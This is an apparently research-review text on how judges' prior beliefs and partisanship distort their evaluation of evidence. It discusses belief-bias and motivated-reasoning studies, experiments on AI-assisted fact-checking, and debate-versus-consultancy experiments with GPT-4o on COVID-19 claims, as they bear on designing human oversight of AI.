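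Two British experiments suggest that people rely more on their politics when they have to work out percentages themselves. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, replaced gun control with the question of whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms had increased support for extremism in German towns. They compared people who scored high and low on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale of attachment to authority and tradition. In the second experiment, high scorers read the table correctly 64% of the time when it showed an increase in extremism, but only 31% of the time when it showed a decrease. When the researchers showed the table again with the percentages filled in, high scorers read it correctly 64% and 62% of the time. Low scorers had leaned the other way, and their gap narrowed from 19 points to 13.

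In the first experiment, participants had instead received a paragraph that worked through the calculation and gave the percentages at the end. This barely reduced the bias, perhaps because many people didn't read it. Neither experiment had a group that saw the same table twice without help, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the bias nearly vanished among high scorers when they could see the answer at a glance, and survived when they had to read a paragraph to find it, which is usually closer to what an AI's argument requires of a judge.

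### Belief bias in logic problems

Prior knowledge, like political loyalty, can lead people to misjudge an argument by its conclusion. For example, the following argument is valid, because its conclusion must be true if its premises are: no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. Many people reject it because they know that cigarettes are addictive, which is an example of belief bias.

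The standard experiment, by Evans and colleagues in 1983, crossed valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the share of arguments of each type that people accepted as valid:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
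| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

People accepted believable conclusions far more often. They also seemed to reason better about unbelievable conclusions, because validity raised acceptance of those by 38 points but made no difference for believable ones. For almost three decades, researchers mostly proposed theories to explain this apparent difference in reasoning. According to one, people accept a conclusion they already believe and check the logic only when the conclusion looks wrong.

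In 2010, Dube and colleagues argued that the second pattern came from faulty measurement. Differences between percentages are misleading when one pair is near 100%. Suppose someone separates valid from invalid arguments equally well in both columns, with a *d*′ of 1. If they accept 50% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, they will accept 84% of the valid ones, a difference of 34 points. If they accept 84% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, they will accept 98% of the valid ones, a difference of only 14 points. The difference shrinks because they are more willing to answer "valid" when the conclusion is believable, even though they reason equally well in both cases.

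The 1983 percentages don't fit this explanation especially well. They give a *d*′ of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.3 for unbelievable ones, so the difference remains on a better scale. But a single experiment can easily mislead. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 experiments, with 993 participants in total, and found that believability generally did not change how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) used a different model and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Belief bias is response bias*.

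However, the meta-analysis also found that the effect of belief depended on reasoning ability. *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes an earlier study, also by Trippas and colleagues, in which belief affected accuracy itself when people of higher cognitive ability judged complex arguments without a time limit.

This dispute matters for the formula that separates skill (*s*) from belief (*k*). If belief only changes how readily people say "valid", each judge has a single *s*. If belief changes the reasoning itself, a judge has a different *s* for welcome and unwelcome claims. The evidence favours the first view for most people and most problems. Unfortunately, the exceptions involve able people taking their time over difficult arguments, as judges would in a good oversight experiment.

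### Motive or prior belief

Belief bias shows that a prior belief can distort people's judgment of an argument even when they have no group to defend, as on the question of whether cigarettes are addictive. This makes Kahan's result harder to interpret, because liberals and conservatives differ in what they expect gun laws to do as well as in what they want to be true.

Bayes' rule shows how similar the two can look. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a gun ban reduces crime, and then sees a study which reports that it does. The reader assumes that half of all such studies are sound. Sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones might as well toss a coin. If the study is sound, the chance that it would report a reduction is

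0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If it is unsound, the chance is 0.5. After seeing the result, the reader should therefore put the probability that the study is sound at

0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5) = 34%

A second reader, who started out 80% sure that bans reduce crime, should put it at 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or 60%. The two readers' estimates of the same study's quality differ by 26 points. Each trusts the study more if it supports what they already believed, even though neither wants a particular answer to be true. They are reasoning like someone who doubts a thermometer that reads 40 degrees in a snowstorm.

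A third reader has no idea whether bans work and should therefore put the probability at 50%, but marks the study down to 34% because they dislike a result that embarrasses their party. An experimenter who knows only each person's party and their rating of the study can't distinguish the third reader from the first.

Gustafsson and colleagues argue that Kahan's participants had to report what the table showed, and that their beliefs about gun laws had no bearing on that. They conclude that the biased answers were irrational whatever caused them, although they accept that the task can't show whether the cause was a motive or a prior belief. They add that motivated reasoning may have shaped the prior beliefs too, for instance through people's choice of news.

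Their first point seems too strong. Someone who can't work out the table still has to choose an answer. If real studies tend to find what is true, it is reasonable to guess that this one found what you already believe. That strategy failed here only because the researchers had invented the data and assigned the correct answer at random. This also explains the effect of showing the percentages, because people who can see the answer don't need to guess.

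Kahan's data suggest that expectations mattered. A person of average numeracy and moderate politics was 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban had increased crime than when it showed a decrease. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected a ban to be ineffective. The effect is about as large as the partisan gap among less numerate participants, and group loyalty is unlikely to explain it.

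Tappin, Pennycook and Rand developed the general criticism in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021). Researchers can randomly assign which result people see, but not their party, and party is correlated with many factual beliefs. If Democrats and Republicans judge the same evidence differently, the cause could be either party loyalty or prior beliefs. In three studies, Tappin and colleagues measured people's factual beliefs beforehand and controlled for them. Political identity still had an effect, but it was no stronger among more sophisticated thinkers. Those thinkers did, fairly consistently, rely more on their prior factual beliefs, which would explain how capable people could become more polarized without caring more about their party.

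Stagnaro and colleagues also controlled for prior beliefs. People were still 8 points more likely to read the table correctly when it suited their political identity, and a further 6 points more likely when it matched what they already believed. Numeracy didn't change either effect.

However, this kind of adjustment is only as good as the measurement of belief. One or two survey questions capture only part of what someone thinks about gun laws. The analysis may attribute the effect of whatever they miss to political identity, so the 8-point estimate could be too high.

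### Thaler's design

The economist Michael Thaler avoided this problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2024) by choosing a message for each person that their beliefs could not help them judge, rather than trying to measure everything they believed.

Participants first answered a factual question with a number, for instance about crime under President Obama. They had to give their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the correct answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and participants estimated the probability that the source was truthful.

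Let *p* be the probability that the source is truthful before the message arrives, and *g* the probability the participant gives to the answer being higher. After the message "higher", Bayes' rule gives

P(truthful) = *pg* / [*pg* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

If the participant's number really is their median, *g* is ½ and the formula reduces to *p*. The message is therefore no evidence about the source, whatever its direction and however strong the participant's opinions. A Republican and a Democrat with very different guesses should both leave *p* unchanged. If people put more trust in messages that favour their party, different prior beliefs can't be the reason.

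Thaler found that participants put more trust in news that favored their political party, even though they earned more for accurate answers. The bias appeared in judgments about immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. This is the best evidence that motive causes some of the partisan difference in how people judge evidence.

The design depends on people knowing and reporting their own median. Suppose *p* is ½ and a participant thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is higher than the number they gave. They should then give the message "higher" a 60% chance of being true and the message "lower" a 40% chance, a gap of 20 points even without motivated reasoning. Such errors could produce Thaler's result only if people reported numbers less partisan than their real beliefs. If they instead exaggerate to make the other party look bad,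 as survey respondents may do, they would privately expect the truth to be less flattering to their own side than their stated number. They should then put more trust in the unwelcome message, which would hide motivated reasoning in this design.

### Analytic thinking and partisan answers

In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked 3,446 people to judge real and fake political headlines, and measured their analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of Shaw and Nave's puzzles. People who scored higher on the test were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, even when the headlines suited their own politics. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Kahan were right about numeracy, because more capable judges would then be no better than others at recognising unwelcome truths. If analytic thinkers mainly used their ability to defend their side,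 they should have been more willing than others to believe fake headlines that flattered it.

A person can be good at telling true from false and still favour their own side, so this doesn't show that careful thinkers are free of bias. In Hubeny's studies too, reflection was associated with skill but not reliably with the effect of belief. In Stagnaro's results, numeracy improved accuracy but did not change the partisan gap. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, people compared two fictitious studies. More numerate people were better at telling the outcomes apart, but the results were inconclusive about whether numeracy changed how much their attitudes influenced them. Overall, better reasoners seem to have a higher *s* and about the same *k* as everyone else.

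The headline task is also easier than Kahan's. Fake headlines are often implausible, so people can reject many of them with a moment's thought and some general knowledge. The gun table is hard and has tempting shortcuts to a wrong answer. An AI system that argues skilfully for a false answer would probably give judges a problem more like the gun table.

All these experiments rely on people's answers expressing what they think, but partisans may also answer a survey to show support for their party. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by paying some people small sums for correct answers to questions that usually divide the parties, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. The payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller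 amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Apparently, many people who had confidently given their party's answer were aware that they didn't know the correct one.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, also paid for correct answers and let people look for information before answering. They concluded that cheering inflates partisan disagreement only modestly. The payments did not change which sources people chose, and participants still preferred those that suited their politics, as they did in their ordinary web browsing. Rathje and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, found that payments reduced partisan bias in judging headlines by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true headlines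 that favoured the other side.

It is unclear why paying people for correct answers makes them look less partisan. Payment may lead them to admit what they already believed, to think harder and change their minds, or to give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct. Whichever explanation is right, oversight experiments have reason to pay judges for correct answers. Unpaid judges will look more partisan than they need to, and the experimenter can't tell whether their answers reflect bad judgment or party loyalty. Payment doesn't remove the problem, though, since Thaler's participants were biased even though they were paid.

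### How a contested subject reorders judges

Whether *k* comes from a motive or an honest prior belief matters mainly for deciding what counts as a mistake. A judge who is asked whether a claim is true should use what they know about the subject, and marking this as bias would penalize good judgment. But if the question is whether an argument supports its conclusion, the judge's opinion of the conclusion is mostly irrelevant. Experimenters who ask whether a claim is true, then interpret the answers as judgments of the argument, will overestimate bias.

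People can favour one answer even when the subject isn't political. In Gustafsson and colleagues' first experiment, people who scored high on authoritarianism read the skin-cream table correctly 68% of the time when the cream had helped, but only 36% of the time when it had made rashes worse, probably because people expect a medicine to work. The second experiment didn't repeat this result, but the researchers mention similar results from other teams. The skin-cream task may therefore be a biased baseline for measuring skill, and the researchers recommend using a neutral topic where both outcomes seem equally likely.

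On a politically contested subject, a less skilled judge can outscore a more skilled one. By Kahan's estimates, a less numerate person who saw a welcome result in the gun table was about 18 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than a highly numerate person who saw an unwelcome one. On the skin cream table, the highly numerate person would have done much better. Stagnaro's more reliable figures imply a smaller distortion. By those figures, if every correct answer in a test suited one party, two equally numerate people from opposite parties would score about 9 points apart, which could hide or reverse any smaller difference in skill.

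Even with a balanced set of questions, a contested subject can reveal less about skill than a neutral one. Gustafsson and colleagues balanced their questions by using both outcomes for each subject. In the first experiment, highly numerate people were right 88.5% of the time about the skin cream and 68.3% of the time about prayer rooms. People with low numeracy scored 40.8% and 47.0%, and the difference between those two scores could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups was therefore 48 points on the neutral subject and 21 on the contested one. In the second experiment, the gaps were 46 and 30 points.

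Partisan beliefs can't easily explain all of this loss. Suppose numerate people read the prayer-room table as skilfully as the skin-cream one, and their beliefs only pulled their answers towards one side. For their average to fall from 88.5% to 68.3%, their accuracy on welcome and unwelcome results would have to differ by about 60 points. The actual difference was about 16 points, even among the people with the strongest views in that experiment. Something else must have made numerate people less accurate, and the researchers suggest that a familiar controversy gave them a ready answer and so less reason to calculate.

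The smaller the gap between strong and weak judges, the more verdicts it takes to tell them apart. Given the percentages from these two experiments, an experimenter would need roughly three to seven times as many verdicts on prayer rooms as on skin cream to distinguish numerate from less numerate people with the same confidence, and few debate experiments could collect that many.

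## Fact-checking with AI help

Fact-checking experiments can collect many verdicts because a judge needs only a minute or so for each. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, asked 2,159 Americans about 40 political headlines each and collected more than 86,000 answers. Professional fact-checkers have already labelled many claims true or false, so experimenters don't have to establish the truth themselves. People also choose to use AI for fact-checking outside experiments. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million fact-checking requests that users of X sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

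Using news headlines makes the task realistic, but it also lets judges' prior beliefs affect the results. The requests on X were mainly about politics, economics and current events, where a judge may already know the story or want it to be true. Trust in the AI can also be partisan. The people who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. In a survey experiment with 1,592 people, Renault and colleagues found that when participants knew which model had written a fact-check, their reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

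### From headline to verdict

He, Horne and Nevo (2026) followed the usual steps in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They collected 200 recent political headlines, half of them false. The false ones came from fact-checking sites, and the true ones from fact-checks, Reuters or the Associated Press. In a pre-test, 356 people rated how good each headline would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true. The researchers dropped 43 headlines that favoured neither party, then drew 33 at random from each of four groups: true and pro-Democratic, true and pro-Republican, false and pro-Democratic, and false and pro-Republican.

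The main experiment had 705 other participants. Each rated their trust in eight headlines, discussed each one with a chatbot that gave a verdict and cited sources, and then rated their trust again. In other experiments, participants judge whether a headline is accurate or say whether they would share it. Willingness to share is a poor measure of oversight skill, because people have many reasons for sharing a story. Among DeVerna's participants who could choose whether to see an AI fact-check, those who chose to see it were more willing to share every kind of headline, including headlines the AI had labeled false.

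Researchers usually score the answers by discernment, which DeVerna and colleagues define as the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones they believe. Like *d*′, discernment is meant to be unaffected by general doubt, but this only works if the experiment includes true headlines. If all the headlines are false, general suspicion looks like good judgement. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found more general scepticism in studies that showed a picture with each headline than in studies that showed only text, but no clear difference in discernment.

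### Two early studies of ChatGPT

The first studies used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but they show what people do when an AI fact-checker is wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) avoided politics almost entirely. Its claims came from a collection that people wrote using Wikipedia to try to fool other readers, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. Eighty participants, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true.

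People scored 59% on their own, 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia and 74% with an explanation by ChatGPT. They took one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. But ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly, so people again did slightly worse than the system they were checking. Another group read two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The last two columns below apply the earlier model of skill and belief to the results, with ChatGPT's answer as the favoured side.

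| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Skill *s* | Pull towards ChatGPT's answer *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Explanations for both answers greatly reduced people's reliance on ChatGPT but did not improve their skill. The explanations helped when ChatGPT was wrong and hurt when it was right. Because ChatGPT was right more often than it was wrong, overall accuracy comes to only about 69%. An experimenter who looked only at ChatGPT's mistakes would have concluded that the explanations made people better judges. These estimates are rough because the groups were small. *k* is also above zero for people who had no help, probably because some of the same claims were hard for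 both them and ChatGPT.

DeVerna and colleagues used 20 true and 20 false political headlines. ChatGPT labeled 18 of the false headlines false and expressed uncertainty about the other two. It labeled only three of the true headlines true and four false, and expressed uncertainty about the other 13. Discernment among people who saw these verdicts was 4.5 points lower than among people who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. Fact-checks written by a person raised discernment by 18 points.

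The difference in results between the human and AI fact-checks may reflect only the quality of the advice, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI. The human fact-checks gave the right verdict on every headline, while ChatGPT was right about 52% of them, according to the reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which counts "unsure" as wrong. Participants didn't know that a person had written the human fact-checks, and the researchers added that group a year after the others.

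ChatGPT's small average effect also hid two kinds of harm. Belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them. ChatGPT therefore did not simply make people more doubtful or more trusting in general.

### Newer experiments on partisan claims

In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept corrections from fact-checkers with opposing politics. The 216 participants, about half liberal and half conservative, rated the accuracy of six real and six fake headlines on a seven-point scale. Some saw warnings on the fake headlines from a "Blue Fact-Checker", which the researchers described as leaning liberal. Others saw the same warnings from a conservative "Red Fact-Checker",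 and a third group saw no warnings. Neither fact-checker was presented as an AI.

The warnings lowered the average rating of fake headlines from 3.31 to 2.34 when the fact-checker shared the participant's politics, and to 2.31 when it did not. Ratings of real headlines barely changed, so participants had not become suspicious of headlines in general. But the warnings appeared on every fake headline and no real ones. Participants could improve by following the warnings without thinking about the headlines, so the experiment measures willingness to accept a correction rather than skill in evaluating one.

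In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi had 76 participants at Luiss University in Rome each judge 30 news items in three phases. They could earn money for correct answers. In the first phase, people had written all the false items. In the second, ChatGPT had written them, though participants weren't told this. In the third, each item came with Grok's estimate of the probability that it was true, and some of these estimates were uncertain.

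Accuracy was 82%, 84% and 80% in the three phases, so Grok's estimates did not noticeably help. Between the second and third phases, the share of true items that people rejected rose from about 12% to 18%, although this increase was only marginally significant. Manghi suggests that explicit AI checking may have made people more sceptical. Scepticism alone should also have made them accept fewer false items, but they accepted about a quarter of them in both phases. On these figures, *d*′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.6, so some of the change may have come from people getting worse at telling true items from false ones.

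Participants' politics also seemed to matter more in the third phase. When the strongest possible view on an issue favoured the wrong answer, people who held it were more likely to make a mistake than people who were neutral, by about 6 percentage points in the first phase and 15 in the third. However, everyone went through the phases in the same order, and each phase used different items. The share of items about civil rights and LGBT issues rose from 7% in the second phase to 36% in the third. Adjusting for topic barely changed the result, but it can't rule out other differences between the items.

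*Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) used a single false claim, that a fall in gun ownership had led to Kentucky's lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. An automated fact-checker then stated that gun ownership hadn't changed. In the first study, 302 people's estimates of such a system's accuracy averaged about 70% but varied widely. In the second, which had 1,072 people, some learned that the system was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate.

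Supporters of gun control were more likely to keep believing the claim after the correction. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of liberal and pro-gun-control views was associated with 0.43 points more belief when the fact-checker was supposedly 67% accurate, and 0.28 points more when it was supposedly 97% accurate. Amaddio and colleagues suggest that people use a system's fallibility as a reason to dismiss unwelcome corrections.

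But people with no preference should show a similar pattern, because prior belief ought to matter less when the evidence is better. Suppose one reader initially gives the claim a 70% chance of being true and another gives it 30%. If a 67% accurate system calls it false, Bayes' rule puts their estimates at 53% and 17%, a gap of 36 points. If a 97% accurate system does so, the estimates are 7% and 1%. In the experiment, prior belief lost less influence than this calculation predicts, perhaps because participants didn't quite believe the 97% figure. They rated that system's reliability at 4.99 out of 7, compared with 4.53 for the 67% accurate system.

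The experiment can't separate discernment from general doubt because it included no true claim for people to accept. It also had no group that saw the claim without the correction. And because the claim favoured gun control, only supporters of gun control could appear stubborn.

He and colleagues come closest to separating the AI's influence from the judge's own discernment, because their chatbots sometimes made mistakes about both true and false headlines. These were the average changes in trust, on a five-point scale, in the first of their two experiments:

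| | Chatbot said "true" | Chatbot said "false" |
|---|---|---|
| True headline | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| False headline | +0.45 | −0.78 |

For a given headline type, the change in trust differed by 1.56 points on average between verdicts of "true" and "false". For a given verdict, it differed by only 0.15 points between headlines that were actually true and those that were false. The change in trust depended about ten times as much on the chatbot's verdict as on whether that verdict was right. In the second experiment, the ratio was about five to one. The chatbots probably made their mistakes on unusually confusing headlines, which would make people look less discerning than they are. Still, the improvement came mostly from the chatbots' accuracy, which ranged from 80% to 91% across chatbots and headline types.

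One chatbot searched left-leaning news sources and adopted a left-leaning outlook, and the other used right-leaning sources and a right-leaning outlook. Most participants noticed the difference, but it had little effect on how much they changed their minds, except that in the first experiment, trust in true headlines far from a participant's own politics rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. When people could choose a chatbot in the second experiment, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Both chatbots ran on the same model and had to consult fact-checking sites where possible, so they were usually right about the same headlines. People might be less accepting of a chatbot whose verdicts were also partisan.

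If people improve mainly by adopting the AI's verdicts, they should lose the benefit when the AI is gone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI improved people's immediate performance on news items by 21%, but that their ability to judge new items without it declined by 15.3% over time. A judge in an oversight experiment would still have the AI's argument available, so this decline isn't in itself a failure of oversight, but it does show that people can score well with help while their unaided judgement worsens.

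### Prior belief in each claim

| Study | Claims | Separates discernment from general doubt? | What it used as prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 200 | Yes | Average of a separate group without help |
| DeVerna and colleagues | 40 | Yes | Average of a separate group, plus party |
| Lee and colleagues | 12 | Yes, but only fake headlines had warnings | Inferred from ideology |
| Manghi | 48 | Partly, since each phase had different items | Position on the issue |
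| Amaddio and colleagues | 1 | No | Views on gun control, plus ideology |
| He and colleagues | 132 | Yes | Each person's trust in each headline |

Only the study by He and colleagues recorded what each person thought of each claim before the AI gave its verdict. Political views are a poor substitute for that record. In earlier experiments by Amaddio's laboratory, about 1,500 people saw the misinformation without a correction. Their views on gun control had a correlation of 0.44 with their belief in it, and so accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in belief.

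People who rate a headline, receive a chatbot's verdict and immediately rate the headline again may feel that they are expected to change their answer. Because He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, they can't say how much of the change came from asking twice.

### Which headlines go into the pool

Even a pool with equal numbers of true and false headlines, and equal numbers favouring each party, can make partisanship look like skill. Take this pool of 20:

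| | Favours Democrats | Favours Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| True | 8 | 2 |
| False | 2 | 8 |

Suppose everyone believes 70% of the headlines that favour their own party and 30% of the rest, whether or not they are true. Democrats will believe 62% of the true headlines and 38% of the false ones, for a discernment score of +24 points. Republicans will score −24. Nobody can tell true from false, yet the gap between the parties is more than twice the benefit of human fact-checks in DeVerna's experiment. Republicans would also seem less open to correction, because most "false" verdicts would be unwelcome to them.

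The solution is to put equal numbers in all four cells, as DeVerna, Lee and He did. Some experiments deliberately use unequal numbers. In one, described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), 1,450 Republicans saw posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. This is a reasonable way to find out which fact-checks work on Republicans, but participants could have scored well just by distrusting Trump.

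Using equal numbers of headlines for each side doesn't guarantee that they are equally difficult to judge. In Lee's experiment, conservatives who saw no warnings rated fake headlines that suited them 4.71 out of 7 on average, while liberals rated theirs 3.77. Conservatives may have been more credulous, or their three fake headlines may have been more plausible. The pre-test had matched the headlines for how strongly they favoured a side, not for plausibility. People on the opposing side found the two sets about equally unconvincing (2.32 and 2.45), which is some evidence against a difference in plausibility, but three fake headlines per side are too few to settle the question. DeVerna and colleagues used headlines that were also balanced for believability.

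The source of the true headlines matters too. He and colleagues found that conservatives initially trusted true headlines from fact-checking sites less than liberals did, but the two groups trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. Their initial trust in false headlines didn't differ significantly. Liberals would therefore have appeared more discerning than conservatives if all the true headlines had come from fact-checking sites, but equally discerning if they had all come from the news agencies.

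Balance also makes the test less realistic. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account, as professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters had done in earlier research. If those ratings are fair, a judge who is more suspicious of such posts is using real information, and will score worse on a balanced pool for doing so. The loss of realism is acceptable here because oversight skill excludes such prior knowledge.

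### Who decides what is true

All these scores depend on labels assigned by fact-checkers, whom many people distrust. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, citing concerns about their political bias. If fact-checkers do lean to one side, a conservative who disagrees with a mistaken label loses points for a correct answer, and the experimenter records that answer as motivated reasoning.

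Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another. Their ratings matched only 64% of the time in a sample of 100 posts that Renault and colleagues examined. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* used 15 false headlines, but the researchers realized after the study that one, about bats being the source of the virus, was misleading or unverified rather than untrue. Removing it didn't change their results, but in an experiment like Lee's, one doubtful label would affect a third of the fake headlines on one side.

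The best reply to this objection is to use only claims whose labels people on both sides accept. Lee and colleagues came close to this by choosing fake headlines that both a left-leaning fact-checker and a right-leaning or centrist one had debunked. A conservative can't easily dismiss such a label as liberal bias, although a centrist fact-checker's agreement is weaker assurance than a conservative one's. The standard for real headlines was lower, since they only had to come from a reputable outlet and not have been debunked.

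Ordinary people can also supply the labels. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* proposes inviting raters at random, which makes it hard for an organized group to take over. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that Martel and colleagues found people could trust a lay jury as much as experts if it was large, its members had consulted each other and it represented both parties equally. Labels from a trusted jury are easier to defend, but they can still be wrong.

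Lee's results suggest that claims with agreed labels can still be controversial enough to reveal bias. Participants who saw no warnings rated fake headlines at 4.24 when the headlines suited their politics and 2.38 when they didn't, even though fact-checkers with different leanings had rejected every one. But requiring agreed labels excludes claims on which the evidence is divided, so the test can't show how judges would handle those.

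## AI debates on claims people already have views about

In a debate, the judge reads a case for each answer instead of accepting or rejecting a single verdict from a fact-checking chatbot. One of the answers often agrees with what the judge already thinks. Two experiments recruited judges according to their beliefs to test whether debate would still lead them to the truth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 as their topic, on which many people hold firm and often political opinions. Carro and colleagues chose technologies that few people know much about, so their judges' prior beliefs were closer to guesses.

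### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues started from claims that other researchers had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o screened them against six criteria, mostly taken from Irving and Askell, and the team then chose 121 by hand. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. Another is that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital.

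The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. In each session, a judge called a claim true or false, exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4o, and answered again. GPT-4o acted as either two opposing debaters or a single consultant, with 448 sessions of each kind. It could cite web pages, including misinformation that the researchers had collected for the false side, but judges couldn't open them.

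| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by 7 points. Both groups started well above 50%, so the gain can't have come from guessing, which would have lowered their accuracy. The abstract's figures of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics show how much more accurate each group was after debate than after consultancy, not how much debate improved their accuracy. The two figures differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

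Even that contrast may be due to chance. The researchers tested whether the effect of belief differed between the two protocols and got an odds ratio of 1.55 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74, *p* = 0.13), where 1 would mean no difference. Among sceptics alone, debate's advantage over consultancy was not significant either (*p* = 0.2). The paper suggests that debate may equalize the two groups, but the data are also compatible with belief making no difference.

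If the contrast is real, it may have more to do with trust in AI than with views on COVID-19. Mainstream judges were right in the end 86% of the time when the consultant was right and 29% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 47% for sceptics. Treating the consultant's answer as the favoured side, as in the earlier model, gives a *k* of 1.4 for mainstream judges and 0.8 for sceptics. Their skill differs less, at 0.5 for mainstream judges and 0.7 for sceptics. People who distrust health authorities may also be slower to accept an AI adviser's answer, which is useful when the adviser is wrong half the time.

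Selection and practice also confound the comparison between protocols. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. The initial scores show that they didn't know more at the start, but careful readers are likely to gain more from any argument, so some of debate's 10-point advantage may come from this selection. Comparing the 51 judges' debate results with their own earlier consultancy results would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice.

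### How much the group label predicted

Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%, so knowing a judge's group was almost no help in predicting whether they would be wrong about a claim.

One possible reason is that many of the claims had little to do with the beliefs used to choose the judges. The paper's examples include claims that men often develop more antibodies than women and that flying helped bats evolve protection against viruses. Someone's opinion of vaccines is a poor guide to whether they believe either claim. GPT-4o matched the claims to the survey questions by meaning, but people who disagree about vaccines may still agree about some claims that mention them.

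Another possibility is that the judges' biases cancelled out. The claim about cloth masks is true and the one about hydroxychloroquine is false, but many people who doubt masks would probably welcome both. Suppose sceptics and mainstream judges are each right about 80% of the claims whose correct answer suits them and 45% of the rest. If half the correct answers suit sceptics and the other half suit mainstream judges, both groups average 62.5%, even though belief strongly affects their answers.

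To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record which group's views each correct answer supports and score the two kinds of claim separately. Rahman and colleagues analysed results by the judges' group but not by the side each claim favoured. Their experiment tests people with strong general opinions about COVID-19 but doesn't establish that those opinions distorted their judgment of the claims. The abstract's description of debate as a path toward "bias-resilient oversight" goes further than this evidence.

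A judge's first answer to a claim and their confidence in it measure prior belief more directly. Among judges who started out right and at least 70% confident, 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after consultancy. Among those who started out wrong and at least 70% confident, 33% switched to the right answer after a debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.29). Debate therefore showed no advantage with confidently wrong judges, the group that a test of biased judges is mainly about.

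Debate improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Judges' Brier score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

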